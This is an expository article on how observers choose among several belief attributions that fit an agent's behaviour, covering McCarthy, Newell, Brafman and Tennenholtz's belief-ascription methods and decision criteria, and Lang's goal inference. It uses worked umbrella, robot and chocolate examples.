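# Choosing among several consistent belief attributions: simplicity and uniqueness rules

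## What behaviour shows about belief, and why several attributions can fit

A belief attribution is a claim about what an agent believes, made to explain or predict what the agent does. People attribute beliefs to each other, and also to dogs, companies, chess programs and (half jokingly) thermostats. Usually the observer has only the agent's behaviour to go on, and behaviour often fits several different sets of beliefs equally well. To choose among them, researchers in artificial intelligence, decision theory, philosophy and animal cognition have proposed tie-breaking rules, which rank attributions by something other than their fit to the behaviour. Such rules include assuming as little as possible, keeping the agent's beliefs stable over time, reading the agent as mostly right and reasonable, and taking the shortest description. Whether such a rule deserves any trust depends on the kind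 of tie it breaks and on what a belief is.

### Belief, desire and action

People ordinarily explain an action by citing both a belief and a desire. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, give the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. If Sydney hated beer, her belief about the fridge would give her no reason to get up, and if she thought the fridge was empty, she wouldn't go there for a beer. In general, an agent who wants an outcome and believes that an action would bring it about will tend to take that action unless she has a stronger conflicting desire.

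Inferring beliefs and desires from an action is difficult because the observer has one observation and two unknowns. A woman who takes an umbrella as she leaves the house may expect rain and want to stay dry, or she may expect fierce sun and want shade. Either pair explains the act completely. Engineers face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer what an agent wants, rather than what it believes, from what it does.

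The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) traces the philosophical version of this point to Roderick Chisholm, who used it in 1957 against attempts to define beliefs by behaviour alone. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and wants to stay dry. Any list of the behaviours that go with expecting rain must therefore mention her other beliefs and her desires, which the definition was supposed to leave out.

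Asking her what she believes helps only to a limited extent. In *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, the logician Rohit Parikh (2007) treats speech as one more choice. He compares choosing whether to take an umbrella with choosing whether to answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" when someone asks if it is raining. The two choices usually agree, but logic doesn't require them to. If she says it is raining, hates getting wet and leaves the umbrella at home, she may be irrational, she may be lying, or she may not know the language well, and we can only decide which by weighing the other evidence. Her answers also depend on her desires, as her choice about the umbrella does. For example, a Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason not to say so.

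### Attributing a belief and finding one

Attributing a belief to an agent differs from finding one stored inside it. Representationalist philosophers hold that believing something means having an internal representation with that content, which plays the right part in reasoning and action. If they are right, an attribution is a hypothesis about what the agent has stored, and one of two rival attributions can be true and the other false even though both fit the behaviour. Other philosophers emphasise the pattern of actual and potential behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and party activist. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even with no idea what is in his head.

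Two founders of artificial intelligence held a view close to this one about machines. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. The ascription is useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. McCarthy thought it could be useful even to someone who has the complete program, because the program's state at a given moment may be hidden, a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, and the beliefs may be easier to follow than the code. He would say that a thermostat with its wires cut still knows the room is too cold, since saying so helps whoever has to repair it.

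Newell (1981), in *The Knowledge Level*, defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the agent's behaviour follows from a "principle of rationality". Under this principle, an agent that knows one of its actions will lead to one of its goals will select that action. The principle does not specify a mechanism. To predict the agent's behaviour, the observer takes on its goals, looks at the same surroundings and works out what to do. Newell held that no single structure inside the machine is the knowledge, yet he insisted that the knowledge level is real and not "just a point of view". He contrasted this position with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" (predicting a system by treating it as a rational believer), in which the levels depend on the observer.

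Under Newell's definition, an observer correctly ascribes knowledge and goals to an agent if the agent behaves as if it had them. Two different bodies of knowledge could both meet this condition for the same agent. This fits poorly with Newell's realism, because if the knowledge level is as real as a circuit, one would expect at most one of the two to be what the agent knows. The definition gives no way to tell which.

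McCarthy offers criteria for judging a whole assignment of beliefs to a machine's states, rather than a direct definition of belief. The beliefs should include their own obvious consequences. They should change for good reasons, such as new observations, and not too fast. They should also be fairly consistent, make the machine's behaviour look like a sensible pursuit of its goals, and be no more numerous than necessary. He adds that these criteria cannot guarantee that any assignment meets them, or that only one does.

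The possibility that several belief attributions could fit the same behaviour did not worry McCarthy much. He points out that a codebreaker who finds a cipher that turns a text into a plausible message never proves that the solution is unique, but a second solution almost never turns up unless the text is very short. He expected rival belief attributions to be rare too, because if radically different and equally good ones were common, we would keep running into ambiguities about our acquaintances that we could not resolve.

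That argument is weaker than it looks. People notice an ambiguity only when two attributions lead them to expect different things, so an ambiguity between attributions that always gave the same predictions could go unnoticed forever. Also, much of the behaviour observers have to work with, such as a handful of choices by one animal on one afternoon, is like a very short cryptogram, which can have several solutions.

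### Possible worlds and the candidate set

Counting the rival attributions requires a way to write beliefs down, usually as sets of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way the agent and its surroundings might be. *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*, by Brafman and Tennenholtz, gives the example of a robot looking for a can, which is at place A, B or C and which the robot can recognise from two metres away. Until the robot gets that close, three worlds remain possible, one for each place. The robot knows whatever is true in every world that its current internal state does not rule out. Its belief set is a non-empty subset of those worlds, containing the ones it takes seriously when it decides what to do. It believes whatever is true in every world in this subset, so a larger belief set means a weaker belief. If the robot takes only A seriously, it believes the can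 is at A without knowing it.

Predicting behaviour from beliefs also requires a set of numbers for how much the agent likes each outcome and a decision criterion, the rule by which it chooses under uncertainty. The agent might, for example, choose the action with the best worst case (maximin) or the best average. An attribution is consistent if an agent with those beliefs, those likings and that criterion would have done what the observer saw. The consistent attributions make up the candidate set. Brafman and Tennenholtz treat finding them as a constraint satisfaction problem, and they stress that the machine need not contain anything like a belief, since its "idea" of updating one may be "some complex assembler routine".

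The umbrella shows how large a candidate set can get. Suppose the woman wants to stay dry and finds umbrellas a nuisance, with these made-up values:

| | Rain | Cloud but no rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Three worlds allow seven belief sets: three with one world, three with two, and one with all three. Under maximin, she takes the umbrella exactly when her belief set contains rain, so taking it fits four of the seven. If she instead chooses the option with the best average, taking it still earns 6. Leaving it earns 0 if her belief set contains only rain, 5 if it contains rain and one dry world, and about 6.7 if it contains all three worlds. Taking the umbrella therefore no longer fits the set with all three. The same choice fits four belief sets or three, depending on how we assume she decides.

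The observer may not know what she wants either. If she wants shade, the 0 moves to the sun column, and the four belief sets that contain sun fit her choice under maximin. If the observer allows for both desires, six of the seven belief sets fit with at least one of them, so her taking the umbrella rules out only that she was sure of a cloudy day without rain.

Whether a consistent attribution exists and whether it is unique are separate questions. *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1997) characterises a class of "goal-seeking" agents for which some consistent model exists. It then proposes two criteria for choosing between consistent models and gives conditions under which these lead to a unique choice. The set of consistent attributions can be empty. If the woman carries a torn umbrella that keeps off neither rain nor sun, and in every world carrying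 it is worth less to her than leaving it at home, no belief set explains her choice. Newell expected many such failures and thought that "entire ranges of behavior" might have no description in terms of knowledge and goals.

An observer can always explain why someone chose a torn umbrella by saying that she likes torn umbrellas. Newell notes that one can credit an agent with a complete set of preferences that directly specifies every choice it makes, but he says that this "abandons the enterprise". It also makes the uniqueness problem worse, because an observer who is free to adjust desires until one attribution fits can make too many others fit in the same way.

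Belief sets have a flaw that philosophers call logical omniscience. Whatever follows from an agent's beliefs is true in every world the agent considers possible, so the model implies that the agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs, but people don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Parikh cites a puzzle from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5, and 47 of 93 Princeton students got the price of the ball wrong. The two premises and the 10-cent answer can't all be true in the same possible world, so no belief set can represent a student who accepts all three. In such a case, the candidate set is empty because of a limit of the formalism, and we learn little about the student from it.

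### Three kinds of tie

Some ties are only a matter of notation, and any convention can break them. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same belief, and McCarthy remarks that an observer writing in English could record all of a machine's beliefs in French. Doubling every number in the umbrella table is also only a change of notation, because the woman's choices and everything else about her stay the same.

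Other ties are temporary, because the attributions disagree about a situation that has not come up yet. The observer can wait and see whether the umbrella goes up when the clouds part. McCarthy gives an example from time-sharing systems, which divide one computer among many users. If the system will not run a user's program, it may believe that he doesn't want to run it, that he has just had a turn, that his quota is used up, or that the program needs something unavailable. Each belief would explain the refusal, and each suggests a different test. McCarthy observes that people can often carry out such tests with surprisingly little understanding of how the system works inside.

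Further evidence can also rule out every candidate attribution. McCarthy's house was once too hot upstairs, and the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" that it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly "believed" that the water was too cold. A plumber found that the controller had "tried" to shut off the water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Any tie-breaking rule applied to the two original hypotheses would have picked a wrong one.

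Ties are hard to break between attributions that are prediction-identical, meaning that they differ in content but imply the same behaviour in every possible situation. McCarthy's thermostat is a small example. On one attribution, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK. On a slightly richer one, it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20 degrees and reads 17 in one case, and is set to 25 and reads 22 in another. The simpler attribution assigns the same belief in both cases and the richer one assigns different beliefs, but the heat comes on either way. McCarthy was not sure which attribution was better, though he favoured the richer one for anybody interested in faulty thermometers, which is a reason based on the observer's purposes.

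One could also credit the thermostat with a belief about who won the battle of Waterloo without changing any prediction. McCarthy's preference for economy rules this out. If a smaller set of ascribed beliefs accounts for everything that a larger one does, he chooses the smaller. The same rule gives stones no beliefs at all, which hardly anyone will dispute. Applying it to people is more contentious, because something inside a person may make one attribution right. Dennett and the philosopher Donald Davidson both accept that incompatible interpretations of someone can be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which beliefs the person really has. A representationalist would want to examine the person's internal states before agreeing.

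Another option is to leave the tie unbroken. McCarthy suggests saying that a system believes a sentence only if all the reasonably good assignments agree on it. This is safe, but it can leave the system with very few beliefs. In the umbrella case under maximin, one candidate is the belief set with all three worlds, on which the woman has no opinion about the weather. Because all the candidates must agree, the rule can't attribute any opinion about the weather to her.

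### Three ways to defend a tie-breaking rule

The most ambitious defence of a selection rule is that the attribution it picks is more likely to be true. This requires a fact about the agent's beliefs beyond its behaviour, and some reason to think the rule tracks that fact. The claim can be checked for a few agents. McCarthy describes a program that stores sentences in its memory and acts on what it infers from them, so its builders know what it believes in at least one plain sense. He admits he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if his criteria equally supported an entirely different set of beliefs. Anyone who claims that a rule finds the truth should test it on agents like this, where the answer is known in advance. The defence does not apply to an agent if there is no fact about its beliefs beyond its behaviour.

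A more modest claim is that the chosen attribution predicts better. An observer can test this without examining the agent's internals, by choosing an attribution from early behaviour and checking its predictions against later behaviour. The claim makes sense for temporary ties, which later behaviour can break. If two attributions always make the same predictions, neither can predict better, although one may be quicker to compute with. Speed is a real advantage, and it was one of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs at all, but it is not evidence that the quicker attribution is correct.

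The remaining defence treats the choice as a convention, like the choice of a temperature scale, rather than a discovery. Observers need to talk in the same way, and the rule lets them. Some philosophers would go further and say that being selected by the rule is part of what it is to have the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs on this sort of view to the equator, which isn't marked on the ground, although it is true that some countries lie on it and others do not. McCarthy's criteria lean in this direction, since he calls an assignment of beliefs "good" when it agrees with our ideas of what the machine would believe. If the rule is only a convention, someone who adopts another rule speaks differently but makes no mistake, whereas if the rule is part of what belief is, that person is no longer talking about belief.

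The same rule can be defended in all three ways. Someone might favour attributing fewer beliefs because agents really have few beliefs, because extra beliefs tend to make forecasts less accurate, or because short lists are easier to share. Each claim needs its own evidence. Accurate forecasts of where a robot will turn next support using the rule to forecast turns, but they don't show whether the robot has anything inside it that matches the beliefs the rule picked.

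## How the consistent belief attributions are found

An observer has to find the candidate attributions before any tie-breaking rule can rank them. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's method, the observer makes assumptions about what an agent wants and how it decides, then searches for beliefs that fit its behavior. Stronger assumptions leave fewer candidates. A robot's path across a room can be enough to determine what it believes if the assumptions are strong, but with weaker ones, fifteen combinations of belief and goal can remain after two consecutive actions.

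### From internal states to actions

The model describes a machine, called the agent, and its surroundings. The agent's local state is its whole internal condition at a given moment, such as a robot's position reading and whether it has seen a can. Each action has a definite effect in each possible world, so the agent may be unsure which world it is in, but not what an action would do in a given world.

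For every local state *l*, a belief assignment gives the agent a belief set, *B(l)*, of worlds that *l* does not rule out. The agent must have been able to reach every world in *B(l)* by following its own policy, so a robot that has just turned left can't believe it is in a world where it turned right.

The agent's wants enter as a utility function, which gives a number to each possible continuation of events. Because it covers whole continuations and not only end points, a long route to the can may be worth less than a short one. Under a given policy, each believed world leads to one continuation and so to one number. The list of these numbers is the policy's perceived outcome:

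(*u*(policy, *w*₁), *u*(policy, *w*₂), …, *u*(policy, *w*ₖ)), where *w*₁ to *w*ₖ are the worlds in *B(l)*.

Worlds outside *B(l)* add nothing to the list. The decision criterion then compares the lists by their smallest entries (maximin) or by their means (averaging).

The agency hypothesis ties these parts together by assuming that, at every local state, the agent follows a policy whose perceived outcome is among the most preferred of those available. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this assumption for machines because a device acts on its designer's behalf and reflects the designer's goals and beliefs. That is a decent reason to expect it to hold for a device that works and is doing the job it was built for, but a poor one if the device has broken down. In the more general version in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), rationality is also relative to a stated standard: a system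 is an "as-if agent" relative to a chosen theory of rationality and a setting of that theory's parameters.

To ascribe beliefs, the observer takes the agent's policy, utility function and decision criterion as given and looks for a belief assignment that makes the agency hypothesis true. In a small case, the observer can try every belief set, work out the best policies for each, and discard any set whose best policies do not include the agent's.

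### The robot and the can

In the example of the robot looking for a can at A, B or C, the utility is 30 minus the length of the robot's path in metres. Suppose the robot takes only A and B seriously, and consider the policy of going to A and then, if the can isn't there, to B. The path is about 11 metres long if the can is at A and about 15 if it is at B, so the perceived outcome is (19, 15), with no entry for C.

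A robot that believes {A, B} can do better, because it recognises a can from 2 metres away and so can check both places at once from the point midway between them. If that point is about 10 metres from the start, the robot walks about 12 metres wherever the can is, for a perceived outcome of roughly (18, 18). This has a better worst case and a better average than (19, 15), so the robot should steer between the two places rather than straight at either.

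Brafman and Tennenholtz imagine an observer who sees the robot set off on a path to the left and concludes that it believes {A, B}. If it took only one place seriously, it would head directly there. If it believed {B, C}, it would head more towards those two, and if it believed {A, B, C}, they say, a path up the middle would be better. They reach the same answer under both maximin and averaging, so on their account only {A, B} fits the behaviour.

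The argument is informal, and it skips one of the seven belief sets, {A, C}. A robot with that belief might also start by going left to check A. To exclude {A, C}, an observer would have to compare exact paths, not just the general direction.

We can then use the ascribed belief to predict that the robot will keep going until it can see whether the can is at A or B, and that it will turn right if it sees the can at B. This prediction requires an assumption about how beliefs change with new information. Brafman and Tennenholtz propose one, which they call admissibility.

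### A choice that fits several beliefs

A single choice between two actions usually reveals less than a path does. Suppose the umbrella is now worth more in the rain than in the dry, with these made-up values:

| | Sun | Rain | Dry cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Leave it | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The woman takes it. Going through the seven belief sets gives:

| Belief set | Perceived outcome of taking | Perceived outcome of leaving | Fits under maximin? | Fits under averaging? |
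|---|---|---|---|---|
| {sun} | (2) | (4) | No | No |
| {rain} | (4) | (1) | Yes | Yes |
| {cloud} | (2) | (4) | No | No |
| {sun, rain} | (2, 4) | (4, 1) | Yes, 2 against 1 | Yes, 3 against 2.5 |
| {rain, cloud} | (4, 2) | (1, 4) | Yes, 2 against 1 | Yes, 3 against 2.5 |
| {sun, cloud} | (2, 2) | (4, 4) | No | No |
| {sun, rain, cloud} | (2, 4, 2) | (4, 1, 4) | Yes, 2 against 1 | No, 2.67 against 3 |

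As with the earlier umbrella values, four belief sets fit under maximin and three under averaging. One of the four maximin sets contains all the others, which suggests an obvious way to choose among them, but under averaging none of the three contains both of the others.

The two criteria disagree only about the last row, because the sun and cloud columns are identical. *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2000) discusses a property that the mathematician John Milnor called column duplication in 1954. If a criterion has this property, adding an exact copy of a world already in the set never changes the choice. Maximin has it because repeating a number doesn't change the minimum, but averaging lacks it because a second dry world counts again in favour of leaving the umbrella.

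Under averaging, the candidate set can therefore depend on how finely the observer divides up the weather. If we merge sun and cloud into one world called "dry", a woman with no opinion about the weather compares an average of 3 for taking the umbrella with 2.5 for leaving it, and she takes it. If we split "dry" in two again, she leaves it, though nothing about her has changed. So an observer who uses averaging needs a reason for counting worlds one way rather than another.

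Observing more choices can shrink the candidate set. If she can also choose a raincoat worth 3 whatever the weather, then under maximin she still prefers the umbrella if she believes {rain}, because its worst case is worth 4. With any of the three wider belief sets, the umbrella's worst case is worth 2, so she prefers the raincoat. Her choice therefore separates {rain} from the wider sets, but not {sun, rain} from {rain, cloud}. No choice can separate those two unless some option is worth different amounts in sun and in cloud, as sunglasses would be.

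### Why the observer has to fix utility and the decision criterion

The observer's choice of decision criterion can also empty the candidate set. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision*, compare four criteria. Besides maximin, there is maximax, which goes by the best case. Minmax regret looks at how far an action falls short of the best available action in each world, and picks the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. Competitive ratio does the same with ratios in place of differences. Their example has four actions, each of which wins under a different criterion when the agent takes both worlds seriously:

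| Action | World 1 | World 2 | Criterion that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 60 | 10 | Minmax regret |
| *a*₂ | 40 | 20 | Competitive ratio |
| *a*₃ | 30 | 21 | Maximin |
| *a*₄ | 70 | 1 | Maximax |

Suppose an observer sees the agent take *a*₁. Under minmax regret, only the belief set containing both worlds explains this action. An observer who wrongly assumed maximin would conclude that no beliefs explain it, because under maximin an agent sure of world 1 would take *a*₄ and an agent with any other belief set would take *a*₃.

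If the utilities are known, the criterion can sometimes be worked out from behaviour too, as the table shows. But if the utilities can vary, maximin, minmax regret and competitive ratio can each account for exactly the same policies. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove this for full policies, which specify what the agent would do in every state of information it could be in. An agent using maximin can therefore behave identically in every such state to an agent with different utilities using minmax regret.

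The same problem arises for beliefs. In *On the Foundations of Qualitative Decision Theory*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996) consider agents that rank worlds by plausibility and apply maximin only to the most plausible worlds they can't rule out. They report that, if the observer may choose new utilities, any behaviour of such an agent also fits an agent that has no ranking and applies maximin to every world it can't rule out.

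In the umbrella example, suppose a woman values taking the umbrella at 2, 4 and 2 in sun, rain and cloud, and leaving it at 4, 1 and 4, as before, but disregards rain unless she knows that it is raining. She then takes the umbrella only if she knows that it is raining. A second woman disregards nothing and values sun and cloud as the first does, but rain is worth 6 to her with an umbrella and 5 without. If she knows that it is raining, she takes the umbrella, because 6 is more than 5. If sun or cloud is possible, her worst case is 2 with the umbrella and 4 without it, so she leaves it. The two attributions are prediction-identical for this choice because the women act alike in all seven states of information, although the first doesn't expect rain and the second has no opinion about the weather but enjoys rain.

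Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that their utilities, which depend on both the action and the world, can carry information about likelihood as well as desire. The same difficulty comes up in recent work on language models. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) concedes that observation can't distinguish an agent with beliefs about an unknown fact from one whose preferences happen to vary with the evidence for that fact. It therefore counts as belief whatever part of the agent's decision-making carries predictive information about the fact. This convention is sensible, and the paper doesn't present it as a discovery about the agent.

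So the observer must get the utilities from a source other than the behaviour that the beliefs are meant to explain. For a robot, that source might be the designer's account of its purpose. Any error in the utilities carries over into the attributed beliefs, and the method can't detect it unless the candidate set is empty.

### When at least one belief fits

*On the Axiomatization of Qualitative Decision* shows exactly which policies some belief would explain when utilities are fixed and the agent uses maximin. The result covers beliefs given by an ordering of worlds from more to less plausible. Among the worlds it can't rule out, the agent considers only the most plausible.

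The proof starts from choices that reveal which worlds an agent ignores. Suppose the first woman, with the same values as before, knows only that it is either sunny or raining. If she considered both worlds, maximin would have her take the umbrella, because her worst case is 2 if she takes it and 1 if she leaves it. If she leaves it, she must be disregarding rain, so sun is more plausible than rain under her policy. Repeating this for pairs of worlds gives a list of such comparisons.

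Two conditions are then together necessary and sufficient for some belief ordering to explain the policy. The first is that the comparisons must not run in a circle. If she disregards rain in favour of sun, sun in favour of hail, and hail in favour of rain, no ordering can account for her choices. The second is that her choices when many worlds are possible must agree with her choices when only two are. Suppose she prefers one action to another in some state of information. Among the worlds she considers most plausible in that state, take the one where the rejected action does worst. She must still prefer the first action when the only possible worlds are that one and any one of the other most plausible worlds. The theorem assumes that no two entries in the utility table are equal. The statistician Leonard Savage had earlier proved a result of this type for agents who weigh probabilities.

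This extends a result from *Belief Ascription and Mental-level Modelling* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 1994), which characterised the goal-seeking agents that an observer can always model. According to their 1997 paper, the earlier theorem on ascribing beliefs covered only utilities of 0 and 1, where an outcome either achieves the goal or fails to.

### When the goal is unknown too

Often the observer doesn't know what the agent wants. Lang (2004), in *A Preference-based Interpretation of Other Agents' Actions*, treats a simpler kind of agent, which has an all-or-nothing goal and follows a plan that no other successful plan ranks above. An ordering over plans replaces utilities. Choosing that ordering amounts to deciding how rational the agent is.

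Lang illustrates this with nine places, A to I, joined by a network of paths. An agent at A wants to reach G. The shortest route goes through D, but longer ones go through C and E, or through F, H and I.

| Plans the agent might follow | Possible first moves |
|---|---|
| Only the shortest | D |
| Any plan without superfluous steps | C, D or F |
| Any plan that reaches the goal | Any move |

Lang reads the top row as perfect rationality and the bottom row as extremely limited rationality. The middle row describes an agent that may miss the shortest route but does nothing plainly pointless. He notes that this agent may instead be perfectly rational but indifferent to distance, or that the paths may have drawbacks the observer doesn't know about. Observers who disagree about the agent's intelligence could therefore use the same ordering and get the same candidates.

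Weaker assumptions about rationality leave more goals possible. Suppose an observer sees an agent go from A to D and knows only that it wants to reach a single place. If the agent takes only shortest routes, its goal must be D, G or I. If it merely avoids unnecessary steps, its goal could also be E, F or H. If it then goes from D to C, no single-place goal fits an agent that takes only shortest routes, because it could have gone to C directly.

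The observer also has to decide whether the agent rethinks its plan on the way. Suppose its goal is E, which it could have reached through C, but it has gone to F. An agent that looks for the shortest route and reconsiders at each step will turn back to A. If the agent instead fixes its plan at the start, the observer can't predict its next move, because no shortest plan begins with F.

Lang then lets the agent's knowledge be incomplete but assumes its beliefs are never false. A pair of an initial belief and a goal is plausible if every action so far was a reasonable next step for an agent with that belief and that goal. His examples use two abstract propositions, which we can take to be "the heating is on" and "the window is shut". The agent can flip either one, check the window, or look at an indicator light that comes on only when both are true.

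Suppose first that the observer knows the agent wants the heating on, and sees it begin by flipping the window from open to shut or the reverse. There are fifteen possible initial beliefs, one for each non-empty subset of the four worlds, and only two are consistent with this action. The agent may have believed that the window was open, in which case the light will show whether the heating is on once the window is shut. Or it may have believed that exactly one of the two propositions was true. Flipping the window then makes both true or both false, and the light shows which. Under either belief, the agent should look at the light next, so the observer can predict that move without knowing which belief is correct.

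The candidates multiply once the goal is unknown. In Lang's second case, the agent checks the window, finds it shut, and flips the heating. His text speaks of five plausible initial beliefs, but his table lists six, each with its own goals:

| Initial belief | Goals that fit |
|---|---|
| The heating is on | Heating off and window shut |
| The heating is off | Heating on and window shut |
| The heating is on or the window is open, or both | Heating off, with the window shut, open or either |
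| The heating is off or the window is open, or both | Heating on, with the window shut, open or either; or heating on exactly when the window is shut |
| The heating is on exactly when the window is shut | Heating off, with the window shut, open or either |
| The heating is on exactly when the window is open | Heating on, with the window shut, open or either |

That makes fifteen pairs, and some of them are opposites. If the agent believed that the heating was on exactly when the window was shut, it inferred from the shut window that the heating was on, and flipped the switch to turn it off. If it believed that the heating was on exactly when the window was open, it inferred that the heating was off, and flipped the switch to turn it on.

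Outside information about either half of the pair helps narrow down the other. If the observer learns that the agent simply wanted the heating off, two beliefs remain. If the observer knows that the heating was initially on, Lang's assumption that beliefs are never false removes three of the six rows, and in all three remaining pairs the agent wants the heating off.

That assumption is strong, because false beliefs are often what an observer most needs to detect. In *Inference of the Intentions of Unknown Agents in a Theory of Mind Setting*, Persiani and Hellström give the example of someone who walks towards a locked door without fetching the key, presumably because they think the door is open. Their method allows for such errors and replaces Lang's yes-or-no test with a score equal to *e* raised to the power of the optimal plan's length minus the actual plan's length. A plan of optimal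 length scores 1, and one with an extra step scores about 0.37.

Persiani and Hellström call the set of models that make the behaviour rational an "equivalence class". They search for high-scoring models and calculate how probable each belief or goal is across them, rather than selecting one model. In their experiments, every possible belief starts with a probability of one half. When the behaviour fits two models equally well, these starting probabilities still affect how much weight each model gets, so they act as a tie-breaking rule.

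## Preferring beliefs that assume least and stay stable

When several beliefs explain what an agent did, an observer can attribute the weakest one, which makes the agent sure of as little as possible. The observer can also require that the agent keep its beliefs until new information contradicts them. Brafman and Tennenholtz develop both ideas in *Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model*. A single weakest belief always exists under some decision criteria but not under others. The stability requirement is so easy to meet that it reveals little about how an agent thinks.

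### The most general belief

The most general belief is the consistent belief set that contains every other consistent belief set. A larger set is a weaker belief, so Brafman and Tennenholtz say this one "makes fewest assumptions".

There may be no most general belief, meaning a consistent belief set that contains every other consistent set. One must exist if there are finitely many worlds, at least one belief set is consistent, and the union of any two consistent sets is also consistent. With finitely many worlds, the consistent sets can be listed as *B*₁, *B*₂, …, *B*ₙ. The union of *B*₁ and *B*₂ is consistent, so the union of that set with *B*₃ is too, and so on to the end of the list. The final union is consistent and contains every set on the list. It is the only consistent set that does, because two sets that contain each other are the same set.

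Maximin has this union property. Suppose the agent chose action *x*, and both *B* and *C* explain the choice. For any other action *y*, the worst case of *x* is then at least as good as the worst case of *y*, both within *B* and within *C*. An action's worst case over the union is the lower of its two separate worst cases, so:

min(*y* over *B* ∪ *C*) = min(min *y* over *B*, min *y* over *C*) ≤ min(min *x* over *B*, min *x* over *C*) = min(*x* over *B* ∪ *C*).

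So *x* is still a best choice for an agent that considers every world in *B* and every world in *C* possible. Therefore, under maximin, if some belief explains a single choice, that choice has exactly one most general explanation.

In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, Brafman and Tennenholtz illustrate the union property with Alex, who likes Swiss chocolate and dislikes all other kinds. Alex finds an unmarked bar, and he most wants to avoid missing a Swiss one. He would eat it if he knew it was either Swiss or American, and likewise for Swiss paired with any other country. If his policy has the union property, he will also eat it when it could be Swiss, German, French, American, Canadian or Israeli.

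Suppose an observer knows all this about Alex and wants to infer where he thinks the bar comes from. There are 63 possible belief sets for the six countries. If he eats the bar, the 32 sets that include Switzerland all fit, and the most general belief is that the bar could come from any of the six. If he leaves it, the other 31 fit, and the most general belief is that it comes from somewhere other than Switzerland. So under this rule, the observer learns something about Alex's beliefs only if he leaves the bar.

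The opposite rule would attribute the belief set with the fewest worlds, which makes the agent as opinionated as possible. It often produces ties. When Alex leaves the bar, each of five single-country sets explains his choice, and nothing favours "it's French" over "it's Canadian".

Even when no single world explains the choice, there can be several smallest sets that do. With the same made-up values as before, the woman chooses under maximin between an umbrella, a raincoat and neither. If she takes the raincoat, both {sun, rain} and {rain, cloud} explain her choice. The only world they share is rain, but if she were sure of rain, she would have taken the umbrella. The union property lets an observer combine two explanations into a weaker one, but an observer can't in general keep only the worlds they share, because those may fail to explain the choice or there may be none.

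### Decision criteria that leave several weakest beliefs

Averaging lacks the union property. The earlier umbrella values provide a counterexample, which is not from Brafman and Tennenholtz. If the woman takes the umbrella and chooses by averages, {sun, rain} and {rain, cloud} both fit, but their union, the set of all three worlds, does not. The only other candidate is {rain}, so the two largest candidates have two worlds each and neither contains the other. Neither inclusion nor counting worlds can choose between them.

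In each of the two sets, taking the umbrella totals 6 and leaving it totals 5. Adding the two sets' totals gives 12 against 10, but that counts rain twice, and rain is the only world that favours taking the umbrella. Counting rain once gives 8 for taking it and 9 for leaving it.

If the two sets had no world in common, the totals would add up, and averaging would keep the same choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz observe that the full union property amounts to two simpler ones. The criterion must keep its choice when combining sets that don't overlap, and it must ignore duplicate worlds (the column duplication property). Averaging has only the first property.

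Hurwicz's criterion has only column duplication. An agent following it gives each action a weighted average of its best and worst cases. Here is a made-up example for an agent that weights the two equally:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action *x* | 0 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Action *y* | 3 | 4 | 0 | 9 |

If the agent considers worlds 1 and 2, *x* scores 4 and *y* scores 3.5. If it considers worlds 3 and 4, *x* scores 5 and *y* scores 4.5. Over all four worlds, *x* scores 4 and *y* scores 4.5, so the agent chooses *y* instead. If an observer sees the agent take *x*, the largest sets of worlds the agent could be considering are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}.

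A most general belief can exist even without the union property. Suppose we add hail to the umbrella table, with the same values as rain. An agent that averages over all four worlds gets 3 from taking the umbrella and 2.5 from leaving it, so the set of all four fits and contains every other candidate, even though {sun, rain, cloud} still fails. Merging sun and cloud into one dry world also leaves a single largest candidate. An observer who assumes averaging therefore has to check in each case whether a most general belief exists.

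### Weak goals

Lang proves a similar result about the goals of agents that know their surroundings. A goal is a set of states, any of which would satisfy the agent, and it is plausible if some best plan for reaching it begins with the moves the observer saw. The union of two plausible goals is also plausible, as long as the agent can compare any two plans by preference.

The proof starts with a best plan for each of the two goals that begins with the observed moves. Any plan that reaches the union reaches at least one of the goals, so it can't be better than the best plan for that goal. The better of the two starting plans is therefore a best plan for the union, and it begins with the observed moves.

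If there are finitely many states and the observer rules out no combination of them in advance, it follows that there is a most general goal whenever there is a plausible one. This goal may rule out almost nothing. On Lang's map, an agent that takes only shortest routes and moves from A to D must be heading for D, G or I if it wants a single place. If it would accept any of several places, the most general goal is to be anywhere except A. Moving to D achieves that as quickly as any other move, and the agent would have stayed at A if A had been acceptable too. This goal explains the move, but it also predicts that the agent will now stop at D, which is wrong if it was heading for I.

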